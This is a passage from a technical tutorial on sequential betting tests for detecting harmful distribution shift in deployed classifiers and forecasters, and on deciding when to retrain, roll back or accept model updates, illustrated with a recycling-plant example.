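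When the stream provides no labels, nothing corrects the bias. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model, the error estimator, to predict how wrong the main model will be on each input. Using these predictions directly in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works badly because the estimator is seldom accurate. But it may still rank inputs well enough to separate large errors from small ones, so the method uses only the ranking.

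They choose two thresholds on labelled source data. One defines a large true error. The other decides which inputs the estimator flags. Among the pairs of thresholds for which at most a set share of flags are wrong (20% in the experiments), they take the pair that catches the most large errors. On the test stream,

share of large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged wrongly.

The monitor can count the flags but not how many of them are wrong, so Amoukou and colleagues assume that wrong flags, averaged over the stream so far, are no more common than in the source data. Under this assumption, the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

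They tested the idea on thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, with estimators that explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the error. Their method detected 83% of harmful shifts with a false-alarm figure of 11%, compared with 67% and 41% for the direct substitution. On US census data, they applied models trained on one state's 2014 data to other states and years. Their method detected 48% of harmful shifts there, and the direct substitution detected 1%.

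These results come from a more sensitive version of the test, which checks whether flagged large errors have become more common. Their rate can also rise if the estimator flags more of the same errors, so an alarm from this version is weaker evidence that the model has become worse.

### Following a model that keeps changing

Schirmer and colleagues extend this approach to test-time adaptation. The model used on photograph k is now pₖ, and the running risk averages the error of p₁ on the first photograph, p₂ on the second and so on. The null hypothesis compares this average with the source risk of the original model, p₀. They use the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus its largest class probability, so they need no error estimator.

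Call a prediction uncertain if this number exceeds a cut-off, and confident otherwise. The error rate is then

P(wrong) = P(uncertain and wrong) + P(confident and wrong).

The uncertain predictions that are wrong are all the uncertain ones minus those that are right, so

P(wrong) = P(uncertain) − P(uncertain and right) + P(confident and wrong).

Without labels, only the first term on the right is visible. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, averaged over the stream,

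P(uncertain and right) ≤ P₀(uncertain and right) + P(confident and wrong),

where P₀ refers to the original model on source data. Substituting this into the previous line gives

P(wrong) ≥ P(uncertain) − P₀(uncertain and right).

The monitor can estimate the first term on the right from the unlabelled stream and the second from labelled source data. It turns these estimates into a lower confidence sequence and applies the same alarm rule as before. For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, the bound concerns losses above a threshold τ, and a factor of τ makes it looser.

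A false positive is a correct prediction that the model is unsure about, and a false negative is a mistake that it makes with confidence. The assumption allows false positives to become more common than they were in the source data, but only by as much as the false negatives on the stream offset.

The table applies the bound to three possible states of the plant. In the source data, the classifier is uncertain and right on 5% of photographs, uncertain and wrong on 3%, and confident and wrong on 1%.

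| State of the stream | Uncertain and right | Uncertain and wrong | Confident and wrong | True error | Lower bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick dust | 7% | 18% | 3% | 21% | 20% | holds |
| Thin dust | 20% | 5% | 1% | 6% | 20% | fails |
| Confident mistakes | 5% | 3% | 30% | 33% | 3% | holds |

Thick dust correctly triggers an alarm at the threshold of 11.5%. Thin dust makes the classifier uncertain about photographs that it still classifies correctly, so the alarm is false. The monitor receives the same data in both cases, a stream on which 25% of predictions are uncertain. Only the correct labels can distinguish the two cases, which is why Schirmer and colleagues concede that checking the assumption requires a labelled test stream.

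The last row shows that the assumption protects only against false alarms. When the classifier assigns high confidence to its wrong predictions, the bound is valid but far too low, and the monitor raises no alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues' assumption is weaker than the one Amoukou and colleagues make, which has no term for confident mistakes. After every update, they also run the model on the labelled source sample again and choose the cut-off that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A fixed cut-off would flag less and less, because a method such as Tent makes the model more confident over time. Adjusting the cut-off takes extra computation. Their default sample has 1,000 labelled images, but 100 worked almost as well.

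### What the label-free monitor detected

Schirmer and colleagues ran the monitor with four adaptation methods: Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. They set a tolerance of five percentage points and a fairly generous false-alarm level of 20%. On ImageNet-C images with the most severe Gaussian noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps (at most 800 images, in batches of 32) for every method. It raised no alarm on clean ImageNet images. It also raised none on satellite images from later years than the training data, where the error rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance.

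Substituting uncertainty directly for error raised a false alarm on clean images when the model adapted with CoTTA. On a set of school portraits spanning several decades, it missed the harmful shift with every adaptation method.

The researchers had the labels, so they could check their assumption. It held most of the time in nearly every run, with small violations early in some streams, but it failed throughout for the unadapted model under severe noise. They explain that the cut-off never moves if the model never changes. The evidence for this monitor is therefore weaker when the model is not adapted.

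They also made a model collapse on purpose by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images. After a few steps, the model put every image in the same class. They set the tolerance at 20 points so that the mild noise alone would not trigger an alarm, and the monitor raised one shortly after the collapse.

The repeated calibration probably explains this result, which may seem surprising because a collapsed model can be extremely confident. A model that gives one answer to everything is also wrong on almost all labelled source images, so the cut-off that best identifies its mistakes flags nearly every prediction. The share of uncertain predictions then jumps towards 100%, and so does the lower bound. If this explanation is right, the monitor would be worse at detecting an update that makes the model inaccurate on dusty photographs but leaves it accurate on clean ones.

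Uncertainty failed as a substitute for error with T3A and STAD, which are among the last-layer methods that at first make uncertainty almost the same for all inputs. The bound became so loose that the alarm failed under severe shifts. Using the distance to the nearest prototype as the substitute gave tighter bounds. Engineers therefore have to choose a substitute that suits the adaptation method, and they need labels to check whether it works.

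Even when the assumption holds, the label-free alarm cannot go off before the labelled one, because its lower bound is never higher. Both alarms test an average since deployment, so both take longer to detect a shift that happens late.

### Reweighting the reference data

WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, needs labels, but it handles harmless changes differently. It starts from a standard conformal martingale, which ranks each new value among earlier ones, and applies it to the size of the model's prediction errors.

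Suppose 20% of the patients in a sepsis model's reference data are under 40, but 60% of its new patients are. Younger patients are easier to predict, so small errors become more common. An ordinary conformal test eventually raises an alarm, although the model predicts each age group as well as before. WATCH gives every younger reference patient a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and every older one a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted reference sample then has the same age mix as the new patients, so the ranks of the new patients' errors are uniform again.

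In general, the weight of input x is q(x)/p(x), its density among new inputs divided by its density in the source data. WATCH estimates this ratio by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from source inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an input a 75% probability of being new, that input gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

The null hypothesis is therefore that the relationship between input and label has not changed and that the weights are correct. If many new patients are older than anyone in the reference data, no weighting can supply the missing cases, and the test should raise an alarm.

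A second conformal test, which examines only the inputs, runs alongside. When its wealth passes a set level, WATCH starts to reweight. It also helps to diagnose an alarm from the main test:

- If the input-only test has detected a change too, WATCH attributes the alarm to an input shift too extreme for reweighting.
- If the input-only test has detected nothing, WATCH attributes the alarm to a concept shift.

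The customer's new rule on black trays would produce the second pattern. The diagnosis can be wrong if both kinds of shift happen together, because dust on the lens would then hide the new rule. It can also be wrong if the input-only test is too slow to detect a change.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on survey data about medical spending, with a mild input shift after 500 observations. The ordinary conformal test raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10 images, WATCH raised no alarm for slight brightening but did when most images were severely brightened.

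They then introduced concept shifts and compared the detection delay with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which monitored how often the model's prediction intervals missed the true value. The first two columns of figures are for tests with a 1% lifetime limit on false alarms. The other two are for versions that restart, with an average run length of 20,000.

| Dataset | WATCH, lifetime limit | Risk test, lifetime limit | WATCH, restarting | Risk test, restarting |
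|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a lifetime limit, WATCH detected the shift three to five times faster. Restarting removed most of this advantage, so much of the other method's delay probably came from averaging over the time before the shift. The restarting version of WATCH still took far less time to run, at under a second compared with more than a minute for the other method.

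Unlike the other method, WATCH reacts to any change in the distribution of errors, including an improvement. In one simulation, the classifier that estimated the weights was too simple for the shift, and WATCH raised an alarm because the prediction intervals contained the true value more often than intended.

### A missing assumption in WATCH

Early versions of the WATCH paper contained a theorem that was too general. It stated that if the weights are correct, the weighted ranks are uniform and independent of one another under any data distribution. Prinster and colleagues found the mistake while reviewing the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5, and published a correction with a counterexample.

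The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. The third is always 1 if they are 0 and then 1, always 0 if they are 1 and then 0, and another fair toss if they are equal. Each weighted rank is exactly uniform by itself, but when the second rank is below 1/2, the third has a mean of 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who waits for this and then multiplies their wealth by 3/2 − p, where p is the third rank, gains 3/2 − 5/12 − 1 = 1/12, or about 8.3%, on average even though the null hypothesis is true, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

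The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which the next observation can depend on which values have occurred but not on their order. Independent observations satisfy this condition, and the null hypothesis that WATCH tests assumes independence, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

The practical algorithm also has a gap in its guarantee. Once reweighting starts, WATCH compares every new observation with the same fixed reference sample, so the ranks share that sample's errors. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem then directly covers only the first reweighted observation. To restore the guarantee, they would need a fresh reference sample for each new observation, or a sample so large that its distribution matches the source exactly.

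### Choosing a test by the labels available

The table compares the methods. In each case, the guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

| Method | Labels needed | Null hypothesis | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Source sample and at least part of the stream | Average error since deployment is within a tolerance of the source error | Bounded loss, independent inputs |
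| Timans and colleagues | Every monitored prediction | Expected loss is at most a fixed limit at every step | Bounded loss; holds for each model setting separately |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Source data only | Share of large errors since deployment is within a tolerance of the source share | Wrong flags no more common than in the source data |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Source data only | Average error of the changing model is within a tolerance of the original's source error | Extra false positives no more common than confident mistakes |
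| WATCH | Reference sample and every monitored prediction | Relation of label to input is unchanged and the weights are right | Correct weights, bag sufficiency, and fresh or extremely large reference samples |

The plant could run two of them together, using the label-free monitor on every photograph and Timans and colleagues' test on the worker's one check a minute. If each has a false-alarm level of 2.5% and the assumptions of both hold, the chance that either raises a false alarm is at most 5%. After a few hundred checks, the engineers can also estimate whether the label-free monitor's assumption holds at their plant, because the checks show how often the classifier is uncertain but right and how often it is confident but wrong.

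## What to do when the alarm sounds

An alarm at the recycling plant means that the entropies probably no longer follow the source distribution. The engineers can't tell from the alarm alone whether the lens is dusty, the waste has changed or a recent update has damaged the classifier. The best response depends on the cause. If the lens is dusty, wiping it will help more than any change to the model.

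### What each response costs

The table lists the main responses, with the effect of each after a true alarm and after a false one.

| Response | After a true alarm | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze updates | Stops harmful updates, but also stops helpful ones | Costs almost nothing, since unchanged data need no adaptation |
| Return to the last trusted model | Repairs damage from updates, but doesn't help if the photographs have changed | Loses any useful updates since that version |
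| Send uncertain items to people | Catches many mistakes at once, though not confident ones | Costs wages |
| Collect labels | Shows whether the error has risen, after a delay | Costs wages, but reveals that the alarm was false |
| Retrain | Can repair a lasting change, once enough new labels exist | Costs the full price and may produce a worse model |
| Adapt faster | Speeds up recovery if the updates help | Lets noise change the model, and can make it unstable |

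The harm done by responding to false alarms matters even if the monitor stays within its false-alarm limit. Suppose 1,000 plants each run a monitor whose lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, and 100 of them get a dusty lens, which the monitor always detects. Up to 45 of the other 900 plants would be expected to have a false alarm, so almost a third of all alarms may be false. With 45 false alarms, a response does more good than harm on average only if its benefit after a true alarm is more than 0.45 times its harm after a false one. Frequent false alarms also wear people out, and Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that they erode trust in the whole system.

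It therefore makes sense to freeze updates, check the lens and label a random sample before doing anything expensive. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) automates a similar sequence. It assigns costs of 12 units to retraining, 1.5 to returning to an earlier model, 1 to a round of test-time adaptation, 0.3 to handing cases to people and 0.05 to each label. The controller labels a random sample of recent inputs and computes an upper confidence bound on the recent error. If the bound is at most 20%, the controller chooses among the lower-cost responses. If it is above 20%, the controller hands cases to people and schedules either a return to an earlier model or a retraining.

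They compared this controller with simpler policies on a stream of tissue images from several hospitals.

| Policy | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Adapt all the time | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Controller without the label check | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the label check | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

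The label check added 5.9 units to the controller's cost and removed all seven violations. The total costs depend on the assumed prices, so the ranking could differ for a plant with cheap retraining or expensive labels.

### The original retraining rule

In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues proposed using betting tests to decide when to retrain. They demonstrated the idea on a model trained on 3,299 white wines to predict a wine's quality rating. The test stream was either 1,599 other white wines or 1,599 red ones.

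The training data was split into three parts, and three extra models were each trained on two of them. For each model, a conformal test martingale ranked the prediction errors, first on the part left out of training and then on the new wines. Each martingale divided its capital between bets with λ = −1, 0 and 1. On the red wines, all three martingales began to rise steeply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰.

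In a repeat with smaller samples and an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines for a neural network and 156 for a support vector machine. A monitor that ignored the ratings and measured only each wine's distance from its nearest training example had a median delay of 29. But that monitor would also react to new kinds of wine that the model predicts well, and Vovk and colleagues note that retraining is unnecessary in that case.

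The rule is to retrain when two of the three martingales reach 100. If the data distribution does not change, each has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The expected number that do is therefore at most 0.03, and the probability that at least two do is at most half that, or 1.5%.

A martingale loses money while nothing changes, so a restarting test is added to detect later shifts, with either a fixed or a variable schedule. The fixed schedule sets a retraining date in advance and brings it forward only if an alarm sounds. In simulations, a CUSUM threshold of 400,000 kept the total probability of a false alarm below 3% over a planned life of a million observations. The variable schedule sets no date and calls for retraining when two of three Shiryaev–Roberts totals reach a million. On simulated unchanged data, a single total took 1.1 million observations on average to reach that level,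 but a quarter of the runs got there before 320,000 and another quarter took more than 1.56 million. Such unpredictable timing would be awkward for a plant that has to book engineers for retraining.

Vovk and colleagues also advise training the deployed model on all the training data and using the three extra models only as monitors. They suggest randomly shuffling new observations in batches before testing them, so that an irrelevant pattern in their order doesn't trigger an alarm. At the plant, shuffling ten minutes of photographs would break up runs of similar bottles but would not remove differences between morning and night. It could also delay an alarm by up to ten minutes.

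They leave open how to retrain the model, but suggest a way to choose the training data. A betting test could start from the newest observations and work backwards until it detects a change. The engineers would then retrain on all the data after that point.

### Does it pay to retrain after an alarm?

A detected change is a weak reason to retrain unless the new model will be better. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes this point and, instead of relying on detected changes, uses past forecast errors to learn when performance is about to get worse. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that when retraining is expensive, doing it after every minor shift can be a mistake.

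*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining policies in 3,933 runs, each with a limited number of retrainings. One policy retrained on a schedule, and another retrained when the recent error passed a threshold. A third used ADWIN, a detector that compares the average error in older and newer parts of a window. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the shift, for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

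| Policy | Abrupt shift | Gradual shift | Recurring shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best when the shift happened once. The error threshold triggered 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the shift, in response to random fluctuations, while ADWIN often missed gradual shifts. On card-fraud data, ADWIN used up every retraining on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. In the same data, 190 of 428 input features had shifted without a consistent loss of accuracy, so even a correct alarm about the inputs would have been a poor reason to retrain.

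None of these triggers was a betting test, which would have caused fewer unnecessary retrainings before the shift. All the models were also linear and received every label immediately. When Dasari let the model learn a little from each label, all the policies did about as well as never retraining. Alarms can work well as triggers, though. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), retraining only after a detected change gave about the same accuracy as retraining at every interval.

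A fast alarm also leaves little data for retraining. In the dusty-lens example, the alarm comes after about 48 dusty photographs, none of them labelled. The rule in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore retrains after an alarm only if the model has lost a set amount of accuracy and labels have arrived for 70% of a training window that starts after the shift. Otherwise it alerts people and keeps the model. With the paper's window of 2,700 inputs, the plant would need 1,890 labels, which would take more than 31 hours at one check a minute.

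The rule is also meant to distinguish real changes in the world from corrupted data, such as readings from a sensor stuck at one value or images from a camera with dust on its lens. It blocks retraining while the inputs look corrupted, so that the model doesn't adapt to the fault.

The careful rule had mixed results. On one stream with an abrupt change, it retrained a total of 60 times before the change across 30 runs, compared with 510 times for retraining at every alarm. But when a retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, simpler policies that retrained often were best or tied for best on all 13 streams. On four streams, the careful rule beat retraining on a schedule, retraining at every alarm and never retraining, but only when one retraining cost as much as 237 to 961 wrong predictions. The engineers could estimate this ratio for their plant by dividing the price of a retraining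 by the cost of a missorted item.

### A gate that sounded in every run

Adapting faster is the riskiest response, because a false alarm then changes the model directly. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, August 2026) reports a detailed test of such a system. Han and Qu used a Kalman filter to correct the forecasts of three large models, which predict the next 96 values of a series and stay fixed after training. The filter keeps a running estimate of the correction and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. The more uncertain the estimate, the more each new error changes it.

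The filter worked well except on weather data, where a short disturbance led to one enormous error. Han and Qu added a gate to prevent this. At each step, the gate computes the squared forecast error relative to the size the filter expects, and ranks this score among the previous 250. A large error gets a small p-value. The bettor multiplies its wealth by

ε × p^(ε − 1),

with ε between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. The gate averages the wealth of 19 bettors with different values of ε, raises an alarm when the average reaches 20, and then resets it.

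If a single score is extreme but there is no alarm, the gate weakens or skips that update. If there is an alarm, the gate treats the change as lasting and helps the filter adapt. It increases the filter's process noise (how much the right correction is assumed to change at each step) tenfold, and lets this boost fade over 50 steps. It also partly resets the filter's uncertainty and changes how quickly old data lose their influence. The protection against single extreme errors is off during those 50 steps.

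Han and Qu ran three versions of the gated system on five real datasets, with three forecasting models and three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs. They did not corrupt the data in these runs. If the scores were exchangeable, by Ville's inequality we would expect at most about 7 runs on average to have an alarm at a false-alarm level of 5%. All 135 runs had alarms, with between 18 and 1,340 per run.

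Han and Qu narrowed down the cause with two control experiments. When they fed independent synthetic scores into the gate, at most 1 run in 60 had an alarm, so the betting code was working. They then ran the complete system on synthetic data with a fixed pattern and independent noise. The data did not drift, yet all 60 runs had alarms, between 33 and 42 each.

The second control is the stronger evidence of false alarms, because weather and traffic do change, so some alarms on the real data may have been correct. Han and colleagues later found that the filter's changing estimate of the noise caused the false alarms. As the estimate settled, the average score rose gradually from 90.2 to 96.1, so each new score tended to rank high among the previous 250, and the bettor made money because the filter was still learning.

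### How the response made a disturbance worse

On the weather data, the forecast errors rose for a while before an enormous error at step 18,536. During this rise, the gate raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps. Each alarm kept the protection against extreme errors switched off and reset the boost to tenfold, so the boost never fell below eightfold.

With one of the three forecasting models, the squared error at step 18,536 was about 9,800 without the gate and 115,500 with it. The average error over the whole run rose from 0.36 to at least about 2.6. With the other two models, the gated system diverged at this step in all six runs: its errors grew so large that Han and Qu stopped the run.

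When each part of the response was tried separately, the uncertainty reset alone reproduced all six divergences. The boost and the change in forgetting each caused none in nine runs and left the average error close to that of the ungated filter, even though the boost was the most visible sign of trouble in the record.

A much simpler rule, which uses no betting test, protected the system better against isolated errors. It weakens or skips the update when a score exceeds a fixed cut-off. Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the labels with large isolated errors. On the three datasets where this did serious damage, the forecast error rose by 268% to 373% without protection, and by 24%, 35% and 628% with the full gate. With the fixed cut-off, it rose by at most 5% on any dataset.

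The fixed cut-off is always on and acts before a bad update reaches the filter. If an ordinary score triggers it, the filter loses part of one update. A false alarm from the gate changes how the filter learns for the next 50 steps, and further alarms can extend this change indefinitely.

On uncorrupted weather data, the simple limit reduced the error for two forecasting models but raised it from 0.36 to 3.41 for the third. Limiting single updates also gives little protection against long-lasting corruption, under which all the versions in the main comparison failed.

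The study tested one configuration of one gate, and the three seeds replayed the same recorded data. The filter also received all 96 true values immediately after each forecast, which no real system could do because most of them lie in the future. When Han and Qu delayed the labels by 96 steps, the divergence on the weather data disappeared, but the gated system still had larger errors than the ungated one with every forecasting model. The study therefore shows that a correctly coded gate can fail because of the system around it, but not that every betting gate fails.

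### Serial dependence and feedback

The bettor can make money without a shift if successive values of u are related. Suppose half of the photographs at the plant show the same bottle as the previous photograph and get the same u, while the rest are fresh draws. Each u is still uniform by itself, but after a u of 0.9, the next one has a mean of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. A bettor who then chooses λ = 1 gains 20% on average.

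Overlapping labels have the same effect in forecasting. Two successive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their true values, so a single unusual value can raise 96 scores in a row. Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation with no learning. Depending on the setting, 2 or 3 of 60 runs had an alarm when every label had fresh noise, compared with 58 or 59 when labels overlapped.

Using only every 96th score removes the overlap and, in this simulation, restores the guarantee. Such spacing relies on m-dependence, which *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) describes as the assumption that observations more than m steps apart are independent. Real streams seldom satisfy this exactly, although distant observations are often nearly independent. If no bottle appears in more than three successive photographs, the plant could bet on every third one. The typical delay for the dusty lens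 would rise from 48 photographs to 144, or about 14 seconds.

Feedback from the model's own updates is a separate problem that can also affect POEM's monitor, and spacing doesn't necessarily solve it. Han and colleagues shuffled the data in their drift-free simulation, which made the order irrelevant, but the complete system still raised alarms in all 60 runs.

A different alarm rule doesn't fix either problem. Han and Qu ran their recorded p-values through two e-detectors, and both raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at a threshold of 100,000.

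### Testing the alarm and the response

Engineers can find such faults before deployment with null-calibration runs, in which the complete system processes data without a shift, so every alarm is false. Each run should last as long as the monitor will operate, or as long as the recordings allow, and should include the real warm-up, resets, label delays and updates. If the system raises too many alarms, simpler runs help find the cause.

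| Run | Likely cause of excess alarms |
|---|---|
| Independent synthetic scores, betting test only | A mistake in the test or its code |
| Shuffled clean photographs, frozen model | Errors in the reference sample, or ties |
| Clean photographs in their original order, frozen model | Serial dependence, or a real change in the recording |
| Shuffled clean photographs, complete system | Feedback from updates |
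| Clean photographs in their original order, complete system | Any of these causes, or several together |

To conclude with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, the engineers need 59 independent runs without an alarm, or 93 runs with one alarm among them. To conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they need 299 runs without an alarm. If each run lasts a week, even 59 runs require more than a year of clean recordings.

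With less data, they could assemble each run from whole recorded days drawn at random. This keeps the order of photographs within a day, which shuffling would destroy, but the runs then share data and provide weaker evidence. The recordings must also cover normal variation, including weekly patterns such as a plant receiving office paper on Mondays. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives the example of contact networks among students, where judging how surprising a change is requires a model of day-to-day differences, including any weekly pattern.

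One can check for dependence directly by computing the correlation between each u and the value k photographs later, for several k. If 10,000 values are independent, each correlation should usually lie within 0.02 of zero. Tests that combine several of these correlations give useful warnings but are poor substitutes for counting alarms. In one of Han and colleagues' simulations, such a test detected dependence in 58 of 60 runs, but only 2 of those 60 runs had an alarm.

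Null runs don't measure detection, so the engineers should also inject shifts of known size. They could blur clean photographs by different amounts, start the blur after an hour or a week, and record the detection delay and the number of missorted items. Some shifts should end after a minute to show whether the system recovers. Dasari's fraud data are a reminder to confirm first that the injected shift harms the model.

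The engineers need to test the response to an alarm separately from the detector. They can trigger the response at random times on clean data to measure how much harm a false alarm does, including several times in quick succession, which is what caused the damage on the weather data. They can also trigger it at the exact moment of an injected shift. If the response doesn't help even then, a better detector won't make it useful. Testing each part of the response alone shows which one does the harm.

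Han and Qu's gate illustrates why tests that inject a shift should cover the whole system. The gate's response was meant to speed up the filter's adaptation, but on artificial data with abrupt changes, the filter took longer to adapt with the gate (128 to 155 steps on average) than without it (95 to 128).

### Monitoring a frozen copy of the model

The engineers can keep feedback out of the monitor by running the monitor on a frozen copy of the original classifier, as with POEM. The three extra models in Vovk and colleagues' retraining rule likewise never learn from the test stream. If a second prediction for every photograph takes too much computation, the copy can process every tenth one. The delay for the dusty lens would then be about 480 photographs, or 48 seconds.

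The copy doesn't remove serial dependence, and it has the same blind spots as any other entropy monitor.

More importantly, monitoring the copy doesn't show what the updates have done to the deployed classifier. The copy's entropies stay the same even if an update makes the deployed classifier label everything as cardboard, and the copy's monitor still raises an alarm if the updates have adapted the classifier to dust. The engineers therefore have to test the deployed classifier separately, preferably with labels.

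The copy is also useful here as a standard of comparison. Han and colleagues compared their adapting system with the frozen models under two feedback schedules that a real deployment could use. The adapting system had the larger error in 29 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and schedule. An operator who looked only at how quickly it adjusted to a change would have missed this.

At the plant, both classifiers can predict the class of each item the worker checks. Their error rates and the copy's monitor together indicate how to respond.

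| Copy's monitor | Deployed model's error | Copy's error | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Low | Low | A harmless shift or a false alarm | Keep the model and look for the cause |
| Alarm | Low | High | The updates have adapted to a real shift | Keep the deployed model and inspect the lens |
| Alarm or quiet | High | Low | The updates have damaged the model | Freeze updates and return to the copy |
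| Alarm | High | High | A harmful change in the photographs | Clean the lens, send items to people, and retrain if the change lasts |
| Quiet | High | High | A changed sorting rule, or a shift that entropy misses | Send items to people, collect labels and retrain |

At one item a minute, the worker can take hours to check enough items to tell a high error from a low one. Until then, the engineers can freeze updates and send uncertain items to people. If they install a retrained classifier, they need a new frozen copy, a new set of reference entropies and a new betting test with its own share of the false-alarm budget.

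## Testing a proposed update before installing it

Suppose the engineers at the recycling plant have retrained the classifier on dusty photographs after an alarm and must decide whether to install the new version. The alarm is evidence that the photographs have changed, but not that the new classifier is better than the old one. For that, they need a second test, in which a bettor stakes money on the new classifier being right where the old one is wrong.

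### Betting on the new classifier

Both classifiers predict the class of every item that the worker checks. If both are right or both are wrong, the item doesn't help to decide between them, and the bettor ignores it. If only one is right, the item settles a bet:

- if the new classifier is right, W becomes W × (1 + λ)
- if the old classifier is right, W becomes W × (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.2, seven wins and three losses turn one dollar into 1.83.

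The null hypothesis is that the new classifier is no better. Its chance of winning each case where the two classifiers differ is then at most 1/2, whatever the earlier results, so the wealth can't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The engineers install the new classifier if the wealth reaches 1/α, and keep the old one if they run out of labels first. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses this test as an update gate for AI agents that rewrite their own instructions.

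Suppose dust has raised the old classifier's error to 20%, and the new one's error is 16%. Only the new classifier is right on 7% of items, and only the old one is right on 3%, so the new one is right on 70% of the items where they differ in correctness. Log wealth grows on average by 0.7 log 1.2 + 0.3 log 0.8 ≈ 0.061 per differing item, so wealth reaches 20 after about 49 of them. Only one item in ten differs, so the worker has to check about 490 items, which takes about eight hours at one a minute.

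If the engineers instead measured each classifier's error on its own random sample, they would need about six times as many labels for the same precision. Some items are hard for both classifiers, and chance variation in how many of them are sampled cancels out only when both classifiers are tested on the same items. A shared sample also lets the engineers use each label for both classifiers.

Smaller improvements take much longer to confirm. Suppose the old error is 4%, the new one is 3.5%, and the two classifiers differ on 3% of all items. The new classifier then wins 58% of the differing cases. Even with the best possible stake, the wealth needs about 215 differing cases to reach $20, which takes five days of checks. The choice of stake also matters more. With λ = 0.2, the wealth typically shrinks toward zero if the win rate is 55% or less, and with λ = 0.5, it does so at 63% or less.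 The engineers can avoid guessing the win rate by splitting the initial dollar among several stakes.

The bet also counts all mistakes equally. A version that sorts cardboard better but often puts ceramic cups in with the glass could pass, even though a few cups can spoil a load of glass. The engineers can give worse mistakes larger penalties and bet on the difference in penalty between the two classifiers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. But this tests only the average penalty, so the new version may still do worse on some kinds of waste.

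### One error budget for all updates

If the engineers test each proposed update at the 5% level, false acceptances accumulate, just as false alarms do when a test is repeated every day. Out of 100 updates that bring no improvement, they should expect to accept up to five.

To limit the chance that they ever accept a useless update, they can divide a single 5% budget among all the tests. One way is to use the shares that Podkopaev and Ramdas considered for repeated checks, which gives test number k the level

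αₖ = 0.05 × 6/(π²k²).

The table shows what these levels require at a win rate of 70% and a stake of 0.2.

| Test number | αₖ | Wealth needed | Differing cases | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | 33 | about 58 | 580 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 132 | about 80 | 800 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 822 | about 111 | 1,110 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 3,290 | about 133 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 329,000 | about 209 | 2,090 |

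The tenth test has a hundredth of the first test's error level but needs only 2.3 times as many cases, because a winning bettor's wealth grows exponentially.

If the engineers know they will test exactly ten updates, they can reduce the number of differing cases they need by giving each test an equal share of 0.005. Each test then needs about 87, or 870 in total, compared with about 1,070 for the first ten tests under the other schedule.

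### Replacing a proof with a statistical test

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and a shared error budget.

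Let Hₖ be the event that candidate k is no better than the model in use, and Aₖ the event that the system accepts it. The theorem on false acceptances has two conditions:

- Whenever Hₖ is true, the probability of Aₖ, given everything that happened before test k, is at most αₖ.
- The levels αₖ add up to at most δ.

The probability that the system ever accepts a candidate that is no better is then at most δ.

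By the first condition, the probability that Hₖ and Aₖ both happen is at most αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that Hₖ and Aₖ both happen for at least one k is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …. With the plant's budget, this sum is 0.0304 + 0.0076 + 0.0034 + … = 0.05.

The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the engineers can use the results of earlier tests to design the next candidate. If they always measure quality in the same way on the same distribution of inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted update is a real improvement. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will find or accept any improvements.

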